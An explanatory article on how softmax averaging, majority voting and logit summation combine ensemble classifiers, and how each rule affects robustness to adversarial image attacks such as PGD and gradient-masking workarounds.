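# Combining sub-models in an ensemble by softmax averaging, majority voting or logit summation, and the effect on robustness

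## What are the three ways to combine sub-models?

An ensemble is a set of models that all process the same input, and a rule that merges their outputs into one answer. People build ensembles mostly for accuracy, because the models' mistakes partly cancel if they occur on different inputs. Ensembles have also attracted interest as a defence against attackers, who can make an image classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. It seems plausible that a change that fools one model will often not fool several at once.

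An ensemble's robustness depends in part on its combination rule, the function that merges the outputs of its sub-models, or members. The three most common rules are softmax averaging, which takes the mean of the members' probabilities; majority voting, which counts each member's top choice; and logit summation, which adds up the members' raw scores.

### From an image to a class

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing one raw number per class, the logit, which can have any size and either sign. The network's answer is the class with the largest logit. To read the logits as probabilities, one applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

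```
p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))
```

Here z_k is the logit of class k, p_k its probability, and K the number of classes. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) points out that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A convenient summary of a sub-model's output is therefore its margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The margin is positive when the sub-model is right and negative when it is wrong. With only two classes, the margin m also determines the probability of the correct class, which is 1/(1 + exp(−m)). A margin of 0 gives 50%, 1.5 gives about 82%, and 3 gives about 95%.

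### Attacks and the two kinds of accuracy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. Research on image classifiers usually limits the size of the modification, most often by allowing no pixel value to change by more than a set amount, ε. Studies using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, often set ε to 8/255, or about 0.03, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Some ensemble studies use 0.01, and accuracies measured at different limits are not directly comparable.

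A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, which for an ensemble includes every sub-model's weights and the combination rule. Researchers make this strong assumption to test the worst case. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the scores or labels that come back, or build a substitute model, attack it, and hope that the adversarial examples transfer to the real target.

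The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and the loss's gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss and how fast the loss would rise. The attack starts from the image plus a little random noise. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε or left the valid range back within those limits, and repeats. A test might allow 100 steps from each of five random starts.

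Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack. A robust answer must stay correct under every change within ε, but an attack tries only some of them, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. Many papers therefore now report results under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Robust accuracy is still much lower than clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) reach 82–94% clean accuracy but only 27–64% under AutoAttack.

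Those robust models owe most of their resistance to adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. The method works, but it is expensive and usually costs some clean accuracy. Diversity training is an alternative specific to ensembles. It aims to make the sub-models fail differently, so that an adversarial example for one is less likely to fool the rest. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, describe four versions that recur in this literature:

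- ADP pushes the sub-models to distribute their scores over the wrong classes in different patterns.
- GAL penalises sub-models whose gradients point the same way.
- TRS adds to this a penalty that keeps the loss smooth.
- Dverge trains each sub-model on adversarial examples made against another.

### One formula for all three rules

Yu and colleagues write the three rules as one formula. Let the ensemble have M sub-models, and let f_m(x) be the list of logits that sub-model m gives for input x. The ensemble's scores are

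```
f_E(x) = (1/M) × [ ens(f_1(x)) + ... + ens(f_M(x)) ]
```

and its answer is the class with the highest score. Everything depends on ens, which they call the ensemble-forming operator.

If ens is softmax, each sub-model contributes its probabilities, and the formula is softmax averaging, also known as soft voting. If ens is winner-take-all, each sub-model contributes a 1 for its top class and a 0 for every other, so f_E(x) is a list of vote shares and the formula is a majority vote. If ens is the identity, which changes nothing, the logits go in as they are and the formula is logit summation. (The division by M makes it an average, strictly speaking, but dividing every class's score by the same number never changes the winner.)

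The combination method has little effect on accuracy on clean data. For an ADP ensemble of three sub-models on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 92.88% with softmax averaging, 91.84% with majority voting and 92.86% with logit summation.

Voting also needs a rule for ties. Ties can't happen with two classes and an odd number of sub-models, but with ten classes, three sub-models can each pick a different one, and an even number of sub-models can split evenly. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, pick one of the tied classes arbitrarily. Yu and colleagues define a successful attack in their text as one that makes the correct class fall behind, but their algorithm stops and counts a success as soon as the correct class is no longer strictly ahead. In their ensembles of eight sub-models, this is the difference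 between turning five sub-models to the same wrong class and turning four. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) requires more than half of the sub-models to agree on a class for it to win, so there is no winner if each sub-model picks a different class.

Papers also use the word "averaging" loosely, for averaging either probabilities or logits. It is also somewhat unclear which operator some earlier methods used. Devvrit and colleagues list the work behind ADP among earlier methods that sum logits, whereas Yu and colleagues report that ADP, GAL, TRS and Dverge all used softmax averaging for their published robustness figures. To compare two results, a reader has to check which operator each paper applied.

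### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

Softmax averaging and logit summation look like two versions of the same idea, one after the softmax and one before it. They are further apart than that. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives, for sub-model m and class k,

```
log p_m,k = z_m,k − log S_m
```

where S_m is the sub-model's total of exponentiated logits. S_m is the same for every class. Summing over the sub-models therefore gives

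```
z_1,k + ... + z_M,k = log(p_1,k × ... × p_M,k) + constant
```

and since the constant does not depend on k, the class with the largest sum of logits is always the class with the largest product of probabilities. The M-th root of that product is the geometric mean. Rescaling the geometric means so that they add up to one gives exactly the softmax of the averaged logits. Statisticians have long had names for the two operations: averaging probabilities is linear pooling, and the rescaled geometric mean is geometric or logarithmic pooling.

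*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun et al., 2026) compares the average to a logical OR and the product to a logical AND. With an average, a class can win if some sub-models give it a high probability, even if others give it a low one, whereas in a product a single probability near zero can rule the class out.

The veto is sometimes useful. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster under one of three beds and two experts who forecast which one. If one expert has nearly ruled out the first bed and the other has nearly ruled out the second, the sensible joint conclusion is the third. Averaging the forecasts in this example puts only 49.98% on the third bed, while multiplying them can put nearly all the probability there.

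Neither rule is always better on clean data. Razafindralambo and colleagues treat both as members of a family of means indexed by a number r, where r = 1 is the average and r = 0 is the geometric mean. They prove that for any r between 0 and 1, the merged model's log-probability for the true answer is at least the average of the sub-models' log-probabilities, and they construct counterexamples outside that range. This guarantee covers both rules, but it doesn't ensure that the merged model matches the best sub-model. In their experiments with ensembles of ten sub-models, the best r was about 1.4 for photographs in 100 classes, 0.3 to 0.5 for an imbalanced set of skin-lesion images, and 0.6 to 1 for film reviews.

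Logit averaging had a clearer advantage in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), which combines sub-models that handle different kinds of input. It gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight, and averaging raw probabilities gave the lowest. The gap narrowed when the logits were divided by a temperature, a constant tuned for each kind of sub-model, before the softmax, so some of the difference came from sub-models whose confidence was poorly calibrated. None of these experiments involved an attacker.

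### Two cases in which the rules disagree

The rules can give different answers, as the small examples in the table show. Each example has three sub-models and two classes, A and B, where A is correct. The table lists each sub-model's margin, with its probability for A in brackets, and the answer under each rule.

| | Sub-model 1 | Sub-model 2 | Sub-model 3 | Majority vote | Softmax averaging | Logit summation |
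|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1.5 (0.82) | 1.5 (0.82) | −6 (0.002) | A, by 2 to 1 | A, mean 0.55 | B, sum −3 |
| Case 2 | −0.2 (0.45) | −0.2 (0.45) | 3 (0.95) | B, by 2 to 1 | A, mean 0.62 | A, sum 2.6 |

In the first case, two sub-models are right and fairly confident, and the third is wrong and extremely confident. Majority voting ignores confidence, so it picks A. Softmax averaging takes the third sub-model's confidence into account, but a probability cannot fall below zero, which limits how far one sub-model can lower the mean. A still wins with a mean of about 0.55. Logit summation has no such limit, so the third sub-model's −6 outweighs the two margins of 1.5 together, and the ensemble picks B. The product of probabilities also favors B, at about 0.033 against 0.0017 for A.

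In the second case, two sub-models are narrowly wrong and one is confidently right. Majority voting counts each near-tie as a full vote for B and gets the answer wrong. Softmax averaging and logit summation get it right because the confident sub-model outweighs the other two.

Both cases could result from an attack. An attacker who found one weak sub-model and pushed it as far as possible might produce the first. The second would result if an attacker pushed two sub-models just over the decision boundary but failed to move the third. Logit summation gives the wrong answer in the first case, and majority voting does in the second. Softmax averaging gets both right, but this depends on the margins. With margins of 0.5, 0.5 and −6, its mean probability for A would drop to about 0.42, and only majority voting would still choose A.

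### Does confidence deserve weight?

Without an attacker, the right way to combine sub-models depends on what their probabilities represent. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work this out in *Every pooling rule has its world* for two sources that report on one yes-or-no question. Averaging is correct when only one of the sources applies to the case and nobody knows which. Multiplying the odds, which amounts to adding two-class margins, is correct when both reports are well calibrated, start from the same prior, and rest on evidence that is independent given the true answer. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.55 and multiplying the odds gives 0.63. If every source's log-odds are too extreme by the same factor, the correction is to divide them all by that factor before adding.

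Sub-models trained on the same data and given the same image hardly provide independent evidence. An attacker also undermines the calibration condition. On ordinary images, a sub-model may be right 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%, but an attacker can search for images on which it is wrong with that same confidence. Devvrit and colleagues note that neural networks often give the wrong class with high confidence on adversarial examples. When they attacked the summed logits of three adversarially trained models, most of the resulting examples fooled only one of the three, and that model's logits drove the sum towards the wrong class, as in the first case in the table.

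An ensemble under attack should not necessarily ignore confidence. In the second case, only the confident sub-model resisted the attack, and majority voting discarded its large margin. But a large margin may also result from the attack itself, and a combination rule uses only the outputs, which don't show where the margin came from. It is therefore unclear whether a confident sub-model should count for more than a hesitant one when someone may be attacking it.

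## How much does a confident sub-model count under each rule?

One measure of a sub-model's influence is how much it adds to class A's lead over another class, B. Under majority voting, it adds 1 if it votes for A, −1 if it votes for B, and 0 if it votes for any other class. Under softmax averaging, it adds its probability for A minus its probability for B, which lies between −1 and 1. Under logit summation, it adds its logit for A minus its logit for B, which can be any size. The sum of these contributions across sub-models is the summed gap, and A beats B if it is positive.

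A sub-model that switches from A to B changes the summed gap between A and B by 2 under majority voting and by at most 2 under softmax averaging, however confident it is. Under logit summation, the change has no limit. Under voting or softmax averaging, k sub-models cannot overturn a summed gap larger than 2k, and some proofs about corrupted training data start from the same counting argument.

Although the two bounds are the same, softmax averaging usually starts from a smaller gap. Suppose that five sub-models all favour A over B, the only other class. The gap under a vote is 5, and three sub-models have to switch before B wins. Under softmax averaging it depends on how sure they are:

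- If each gives A a probability of 0.9, each adds 0.8. Three of them would have to switch to full confidence in B, as with a vote.
- At 0.7 each adds 0.4, and two are enough, since the remaining three add only 1.2 against −2.
- At 0.55 each adds 0.1, and a single confident sub-model outweighs the other four.

So softmax averaging limits what one sub-model can contribute, but a hesitant majority can still lose to one confident dissenter.

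Softmax averaging and logit summation can disagree only when there are more than two sub-models or more than two classes. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001), in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*, proved that the arithmetic and geometric means give equivalent rules for two classifiers and two classes. When the two sub-models favour different classes, both rules choose the class favoured by the more confident sub-model, whereas a majority vote would be tied.

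### Multiplying the logits by ten

Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten doesn't change its answer, because the largest logit is still the largest, but its confidence rises sharply. The table shows the effect on an ensemble of three sub-models with two classes. The first two sub-models have margins of 2 and 1 in favour of A, and the third starts with a margin of −0.5.

| Third sub-model's logits multiplied by | Its margin | Majority vote | Softmax averaging (mean probability of A) | Logit summation (summed margin) |
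|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | A, by 2 to 1 | A, 0.663 | A, 2.5 |
| 10 | −5 | A, by 2 to 1 | A, 0.540 | B, −2 |
| 100 | −50 | A, by 2 to 1 | A, 0.537 | B, −47 |

Multiplying the third sub-model's logits doesn't change the majority vote. The softmax average changes after the first multiplication but hardly changes after the second, because the third sub-model's probability for A is already close to zero by then. Under logit summation, a sub-model with logits ten times as large counts as much as ten copies of the original.

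The scale of a network's logits depends a good deal on its training. In *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022) found that strong regularisation (random dropout, heavy noise and large distortions of the training images) produced underconfident networks, while weak regularisation produced overconfident ones. They also give an example of a four-network ensemble in which one network's logits are so large that they almost determine the average alone.

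Training a model through an average can inflate its logits too. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), a study of decoding speech from brain signals recorded without surgery, trained models on logits averaged over several recordings. On single recordings, the models' logits were much larger than their accuracy justified, although on two of the tasks they were at least as accurate as models trained on one recording at a time. The study averaged one model's outputs over several inputs and did not combine separate sub-models, but it shows that an average can be good even when its parts are badly scaled, which matters if a developer later recombines the parts.

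Multiplying every sub-model's logits by the same positive number can change the predicted class under softmax averaging, but not under majority voting or logit summation. Each sub-model still votes for the same class, and every summed logit is multiplied by the same number, so the largest sum remains the largest. For this reason, *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) warns that scaling the logits before averaging the probabilities can alter the predicted class, whereas applying a temperature to the finished average preserves it.

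### A dial from voting to logit summation

The temperature τ connects all three rules. In place of ens in the general formula, put softmax(f_m(x)/τ), so that the ensemble's scores are

```
f_E(x) = (1/M) × [ softmax(f_1(x)/τ) + ... + softmax(f_M(x)/τ) ]
```

With τ = 1 this is ordinary softmax averaging. Setting τ to 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying every logit by ten.

As τ approaches 0, the formula becomes a majority vote. Within one sub-model, a class whose logit is d below the top class's has exp(−d/τ) times the top class's probability. If d is 1, this ratio is 0.37 at τ = 1 and about 0.00005 at τ = 0.1, so at the lower temperature the top class gets nearly all the probability. Yu and colleagues set τ = 0.1 in their attack to approximate the vote with a differentiable function. The approximation is poor for near-ties. With two classes whose logits differ by 0.05, the top class gets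 only 62% of the probability at τ = 0.1.

At the other end, a large τ makes every sub-model's probabilities nearly equal, and it may seem that nothing useful is left. But the small remaining differences still rank the classes, and their ranking is that of logit summation. The following is a derivation from the definition of softmax, not a cited result. When u is small, exp(u) is approximately 1 + u. For one sub-model with K classes, logits z_k and mean logit z̄, the numerator of softmax is then about 1 + z_k/τ and the denominator about K × (1 + z̄/τ). Dividing, and dropping everything smaller than 1/τ, gives

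```
softmax(z/τ)_k ≈ (1/K) × [ 1 + (z_k − z̄)/τ ]
```

Averaging over the M sub-models gives the ensemble's score for class k:

```
f_E(x)_k ≈ 1/K + (1/(K×τ)) × [ (z_1,k + ... + z_M,k)/M − c ]
```

Here c is the average of the sub-models' mean logits. Both c and 1/K are the same for every class, so the class with the largest sum of logits has the highest score. The approximation holds once τ is large compared with the logits, unless two classes tie for the largest sum, in which case the neglected terms determine which one scores higher.

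It may look odd that a rule with bounded influence turns into one with unbounded influence. The two-class case shows how. There a sub-model with margin m contributes tanh(m/(2τ)) to the summed gap, where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying all contributions by 2τ cannot change the winner, and it turns each one into

```
2τ × tanh( m/(2τ) )
```

Under softmax averaging, a sub-model's contribution is close to its margin m when m is much smaller than 2τ, and it never exceeds 2τ. The temperature τ therefore sets the level at which extra confidence stops counting. At τ = 1 the cap is 2, so a margin of 1 counts as 0.92, a margin of 5 as 1.97, and a margin of 50 as 2.00. At τ = 0.1 the cap is 0.2, and nearly all sub-models reach it, which makes their contributions equal, as in a vote. At τ = 10 the cap is 20, and a margin of 5 counts as 4.9.

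In the middle row of the table, where the margins are 2, 1 and −5, the ensemble answers A at τ = 0.1 and τ = 1 and B at τ = 10. The answer changes at a temperature between 1.4 and 1.5. Ordinary softmax averaging (τ = 1) is fairly close to that point, so an ensemble whose networks were trained to slightly smaller logits could answer B.

### What Condorcet's theorem promises

The classical argument for voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct, and that each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is greater than one half, adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is less than one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely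 to be right.

The probability comes from adding up all the ways in which more than half of M voters can be right:

```
P(majority right) = sum over j > M/2 of  C(M, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(M − j)
```

C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of M. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and 92% with eleven. With p = 0.4, it is right 35% of the time with three voters and 25% with eleven.

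This argument relies mainly on the sub-models making independent errors, and neural networks trained on the same data don't. A blurred or oddly cropped image is likely to be hard for all of them. Suppose every sub-model is right on 70% of images, but they all fail together on a particular 20%. The ensemble's accuracy can't exceed 80%, however many sub-models vote, whereas with independent errors it would have approached 100%. An attacker who looks for one change that fools several sub-models at once is trying to create this kind of shared failure.

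The theorem also compares a majority with a single voter, not with the other combination rules. When reports are calibrated and independent, a vote discards information that adding the margins would use. Experiments are needed to show which rule works best with real classifiers.

### Sums, products and votes in 1998

Kittler, Hatef and colleagues made the best-known early comparison in *On Combining Classifiers* (1998). They trained four classifiers on 18,468 handwritten digits from US envelopes and tested them on 2,213 more. One matched the strokes of each digit to stored prototypes, one fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class, one was a small neural network and one was a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences. Individually, they classified 90.85% to 94.77% of the test digits correctly.

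Adding the four classifiers' probabilities raised accuracy to 98.05%, and a majority vote reached 97.96%, a difference of two digits out of 2,213. Only the median did better, at 98.19%. Multiplying the probabilities gave 84.69%, worse than any of the four classifiers on its own.

Kittler and colleagues say the product failed because a single classifier can veto a class by giving it a probability of zero. Their hidden Markov model often did this to the correct class on the digits it got wrong, even when another classifier was certain of the right answer. The stroke matcher made this worse by giving every class a zero whenever no prototype fitted, so every product was zero and the classes could not be ranked. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the 84.69% overstates the damage to expect from logit summation in an ensemble of neural networks, although a very small probability has much the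 same effect.

In a second experiment, they checked the identities of 37 people from a frontal view of the face, a profile and a voice recording. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. It was 1.4% with voice alone, 0.7% with the sum rule and 1.4% with the product rule. These differences are weak evidence, because one false rejection in 37 genuine attempts is a rate of 2.7%.

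The success of the sum puzzled them, because in their framework it rests on stronger assumptions than the product. They derive the product rule by assuming that the classifiers' measurements are independent given the class. To get from the product to the sum, they also assume that every probability stays close to its prior value, which is plainly false in most applications, and drop the higher-order terms. This is the same kind of expansion as the one for large τ, where dividing by the temperature makes all the probabilities nearly equal.

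Their explanation is that the product magnifies errors in the probabilities. If a classifier outputs P + e where the correct value is P, the relative error in the product is e/P, which can be large even for a small e if P is small. In the sum, the relative error is e divided by the total of the correct probabilities over all the classifiers. For example, if the correct probabilities for a class are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, but the third classifier outputs 0.01, the product falls by 80%, while the sum falls by only about 2%, from 1.85 to 1.81.

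The product rule sometimes works best. *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers* (van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues, 1998) reports its best results with the mean, the median and the product. The product was best for linear classifiers, and the median for classifiers that look up the most similar training examples. So the best rule seems to depend mainly on the type of classifier, and in particular on how it handles probabilities near zero.

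### Averaging logits or probabilities in neural ensembles

For neural networks, the choice is usually between averaging probabilities and averaging logits. This choice has little effect on accuracy but a large effect on the ensemble's confidence. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues compared the two methods using ensembles of five networks on the image sets MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups. Each cell in the table gives two percentages, the first for averaging probabilities and the second for averaging logits.

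| Sub-models | Images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | CIFAR-10 | 89.52 → 89.60 | 84.31 → 87.97 | 5.23 → 2.47 |
| Underconfident | FashionMNIST | 92.70 → 92.58 | 87.86 → 90.16 | 5.15 → 2.86 |
| Underconfident | MNIST | 99.04 → 99.04 | 98.24 → 98.89 | 1.03 → 0.52 |
| Overconfident | CIFAR-10 | 88.67 → 88.88 | 89.43 → 96.17 | 3.03 → 7.40 |
| Overconfident | FashionMNIST | 94.49 → 94.58 | 95.86 → 98.43 | 1.98 → 4.11 |

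Accuracy never moves by more than about 0.2 points. Confidence rises in every row, which helps the underconfident ensembles and harms the overconfident ones.

If two sub-models give a class probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97, the average probability is 0.835. Their logit margins are 0.85 and 3.48, and the mean margin of 2.16 corresponds to a probability of about 0.90. Averaging logits gives the higher result because the softmax flattens out near 1, so averaging probabilities removes nearly all of the surer sub-model's extra confidence, while averaging logits keeps it.

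Averaging probabilities also tends to make an ensemble underconfident. The highest averaged probability can't exceed the average of the sub-models' highest probabilities, so the ensemble is at most as confident as its sub-models are on average. Yet it is usually more accurate than they are. If five well-calibrated sub-models are each 90% accurate and 90% confident, and the ensemble is 93% accurate, its confidence is still at most 90%. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) also concludes that calibrated members need not make a calibrated ensemble, and that if the ensemble is calibrated too, it can't outperform the members' average. This probably explains why averaging the probabilities of the overconfident CIFAR-10 networks in the table produced an almost calibrated ensemble, since the underconfidence from averaging roughly cancelled the networks' overconfidence.

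Averaging logits can make an ensemble much more confident in its wrong answers than averaging probabilities does. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues added heavy noise to FashionMNIST images and tested an ensemble in which each network also made 100 passes with randomly altered activations. The ensemble's mean confidence in its wrong answers was 51.31% when they averaged probabilities and 94.58% when they averaged logits. They also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50% is chance. The score was 84.80% with probability averaging and 42.42% with logit averaging. Noise can inflate logits, and averaging them carries that inflation into the ensemble's output. The researchers therefore recommend averaging probabilities in safety-critical applications.

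Other work also found that accuracy on ordinary data hardly depends on the choice of rule. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) combined pairs of models by adding logits, averaging probabilities, tuning the weights or calibrating each model first. On test data of the same kind as the training data, the accuracies all lay within one another's confidence intervals. Voting also lowered clean accuracy by only about one point in the ADP ensemble that Yu and colleagues measured.

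In *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data* (2023), Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham extended the comparison to both balanced data and imbalanced data, where some classes have far fewer examples than others, because they knew of no earlier work that had done so systematically. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (July 2026), averaging logits was the most accurate method and gave well-calibrated predictions without later correction. Those sub-models handled different kinds of input, so their evidence was closer to independent, which favours multiplying probabilities. The result therefore doesn't contradict the near-tie for networks that all receive the same image.

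### A matching rule for each loss

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) defines a combination rule for each loss. This rule, called the centroid combiner, gives the answer with the smallest average loss relative to the sub-models' predictions. For squared error, it is the ordinary mean. For the 0/1 loss, which counts an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, it is the majority vote. For cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, it is the rescaled geometric mean, which is the same as averaging logits. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, so softmax averaging, the usual default, does not match their training loss.

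What one gains from the match is an exact equation. For squared error and cross-entropy,

```
ensemble's loss = sub-models' average loss − disagreement
```

where the last term is the sub-models' average distance from the combined prediction, measured by the same loss. It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. With softmax averaging, the ensemble's cross-entropy is still never higher than the sub-models' average, but the size of the improvement depends on the correct answer.

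For the two sub-models with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97, averaging the logits gives a cross-entropy 0.085 lower than the sub-models' average, whether or not the class they favour is correct. Softmax averaging, which averages their probabilities, lowers it by only 0.013 if that class is correct, but by 0.55 if it is wrong. Softmax averaging therefore has a slightly higher cross-entropy than logit averaging when the sub-models are right, and a much lower one when they are confidently wrong.

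Majority voting is not guaranteed to do at least as well as the average sub-model. If two of three sub-models are wrong about an image, the sub-models' average error is two thirds, but the vote's error is 1. Wood and colleagues prove that for the 0/1 loss, the effect of disagreement between sub-models depends on the correct answer under any combination rule.

They use the matching rule because the equation requires it, and they don't claim that it performs better in practice. *Ensembles of Classifiers* (2022) gives a reason it might not. Under cross-entropy, averaging logits reduces variance, the part of the error that changes from one training run to the next, without changing bias, the systematic part. Averaging probabilities can raise or lower bias, but tended to lower it in experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

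## Why does a majority vote have no useful gradient, and what stands in for it?

PGD moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so it needs a loss that changes when the pixels change slightly. A sub-model votes for the same class until its margin reaches zero, and margins change continuously with the pixels, so a small enough change to the image leaves every vote the same unless a sub-model is exactly on the boundary between two classes. The gradient of the vote count is therefore zero at almost every image. On a boundary, the count jumps by a whole vote and the gradient is undefined.

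Suppose three sub-models choose between A, the correct class, and B. An attacker changes the image by an amount t, up to a limit ε of 0.03, in a direction that lowers all three margins at the same rate.

| Change t | Margins | Majority vote | Summed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | A, by 3 to 0 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.2, 0.3, 3.8 | A, by 3 to 0 | 4.3 |
| 0.022 | −0.04, 0.06, 3.56 | A, by 2 to 1 | 3.58 |
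| 0.03 | −0.2, −0.1, 3.4 | B, by 2 to 1 | 3.1 |

This image has an adversarial example within the limit, but PGD on the vote count would not find it. Each PGD step is the step size times the sign of the gradient. The gradient here is zero, so every step is zero and the image stays where the random start put it. Random noise of this size usually changes few answers. A tester who ran PGD on the vote count would therefore measure little more than accuracy on slightly noisy images, and would conclude that the ensemble was almost perfectly robust.

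Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation, meaning that adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless to an attacker. Voting leaves the sub-models' own boundaries unchanged, and their margins still have ordinary gradients. In the table, the summed margin falls steadily while the vote does not change. An attacker can use that information by optimising a surrogate, a differentiable function that replaces the voting rule during the search.

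The real vote still decides whether the attack has succeeded. A poor surrogate can make the attack miss adversarial examples, but it can't produce a false success, so its errors can only make the ensemble look more robust than it is.

Attacking without gradients is one way to check whether masking has weakened a gradient-based attack. Devvrit and colleagues ran RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted labels, on about 2,500 images. RayS searches for a direction in which the label changes after a short distance, and that distance can vary smoothly even though the label itself jumps. For a vote among three differently trained models, robust accuracy was 62.6% under RayS and 57.3% under their strongest gradient-based attack. If masking had severely weakened the gradient-based attack, RayS might have lowered accuracy further than it did. The result is only mildly reassuring, because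 label-only attacks have much less information to work with.

### Adding the logits instead

The simplest surrogate is logit summation. The attacker adds the sub-models' logits, runs an ordinary attack on the sum, and tests the resulting image on the majority vote. In 2020, Devvrit and colleagues described this as the only method in the literature for attacking a voting ensemble. Other researchers had already used it to break a voting defence whose sub-models computed at different numerical precisions.

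This surrogate works in the example above because the summed margin falls by 0.6 for every 0.01 of change, which gives PGD a clear direction. The attack succeeds at t = 0.03, where the vote goes to B even though the sum still favours A.

Conversely, the attack may defeat the sum but not the vote, as with the earlier margins of 1.5, 1.5 and −6. The sum keeps falling as a sub-model that already votes for B becomes more confident in B, so the attack keeps pushing that sub-model. If one sub-model's margin responds more strongly to the pixels than the others', its gradient dominates the total, and the attack may use up the permitted change in the image on that sub-model, which has only one vote.

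### Treating the vote as the identity

Many defences include a step that has no useful gradient, and attackers have a standard way around it called the straight-through estimator. They run the step normally to get the classifier's output, but compute the gradient as if the step had returned its input unchanged. This suits a step such as rounding pixel values to a coarser scale, because the rounded value is close to the original. Although the rounding function is flat between its jumps, it also rises on average by one unit for every unit of input.

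Devvrit and colleagues reject this method for votes because it applies only to steps that the identity function approximates well. Winner-take-all discards both the values of the logits and the gaps between them. It turns logits of 9 and 2 into 1 and 0, and does the same to logits of 0.3 and 0.2.

An attacker could still apply the method, but with two classes every PGD step would be the same as in an attack on the summed logits. Treating each vote as a logit sends the same gradient back to every sub-model, whatever its margin. With two classes and a cross-entropy loss, that gradient always lowers A's logit and raises B's by the same amount. The vote shares affect only the gradient's size, which PGD discards when it takes the sign. With more classes the two attacks can differ, because the vote shares also influence which wrong class the attack moves towards.

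### Softening the vote with a temperature

The low-temperature softmax that Yu and colleagues used, always with τ = 0.1, resembles the vote more closely. For two classes, a sub-model with margin m then casts a softened vote s for A, where

```
s = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/τ))
```

The attacker's gradient depends on how fast s changes with the margin. Differentiating gives

```
ds/dm = s × (1 − s) / τ
```

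The table shows the softened vote and its slope at two temperatures.

| Margin | Vote at τ = 1 | Slope at τ = 1 | Vote at τ = 0.1 | Slope at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 1.000 | about 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

At τ = 0.1, the softened vote s closely matches the real vote at margins of 1 and 3, and for the same reason its slope there is almost zero. As the margin goes from very negative to very positive, s always rises by one vote in total, and the temperature τ sets the range of margins over which it rises. At τ = 1, s goes from 5% to 95% between margins of about −2.9 and 2.9. At τ = 0.1, it does so between about −0.29 and 0.29, and outside that range it is nearly as flat as the real vote count.

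Since PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, multiplying all the slopes by the same number makes no difference. What matters is each sub-model's share. Take three sub-models with margins of 3, 1 and 0.1, and suppose that their margins respond equally strongly to the pixels:

- At τ = 10, each receives about a third of the gradient, as under logit summation.
- At τ = 1, the shares are 9%, 40% and 51%.
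- At τ = 0.1, the sub-model with margin 0.1 receives 99.98%, and the one with margin 3 receives practically nothing.

Concentrating on the least certain sub-model is often sensible, since it's the easiest to flip. But B needs two votes out of three, so if the margins were 3, 3 and 0.1, the attacker would also have to flip a confident sub-model. At τ = 0.1, the gradient would give almost no guidance on how to do that. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, adding 10⁻¹² to a number near 2 leaves it unchanged.

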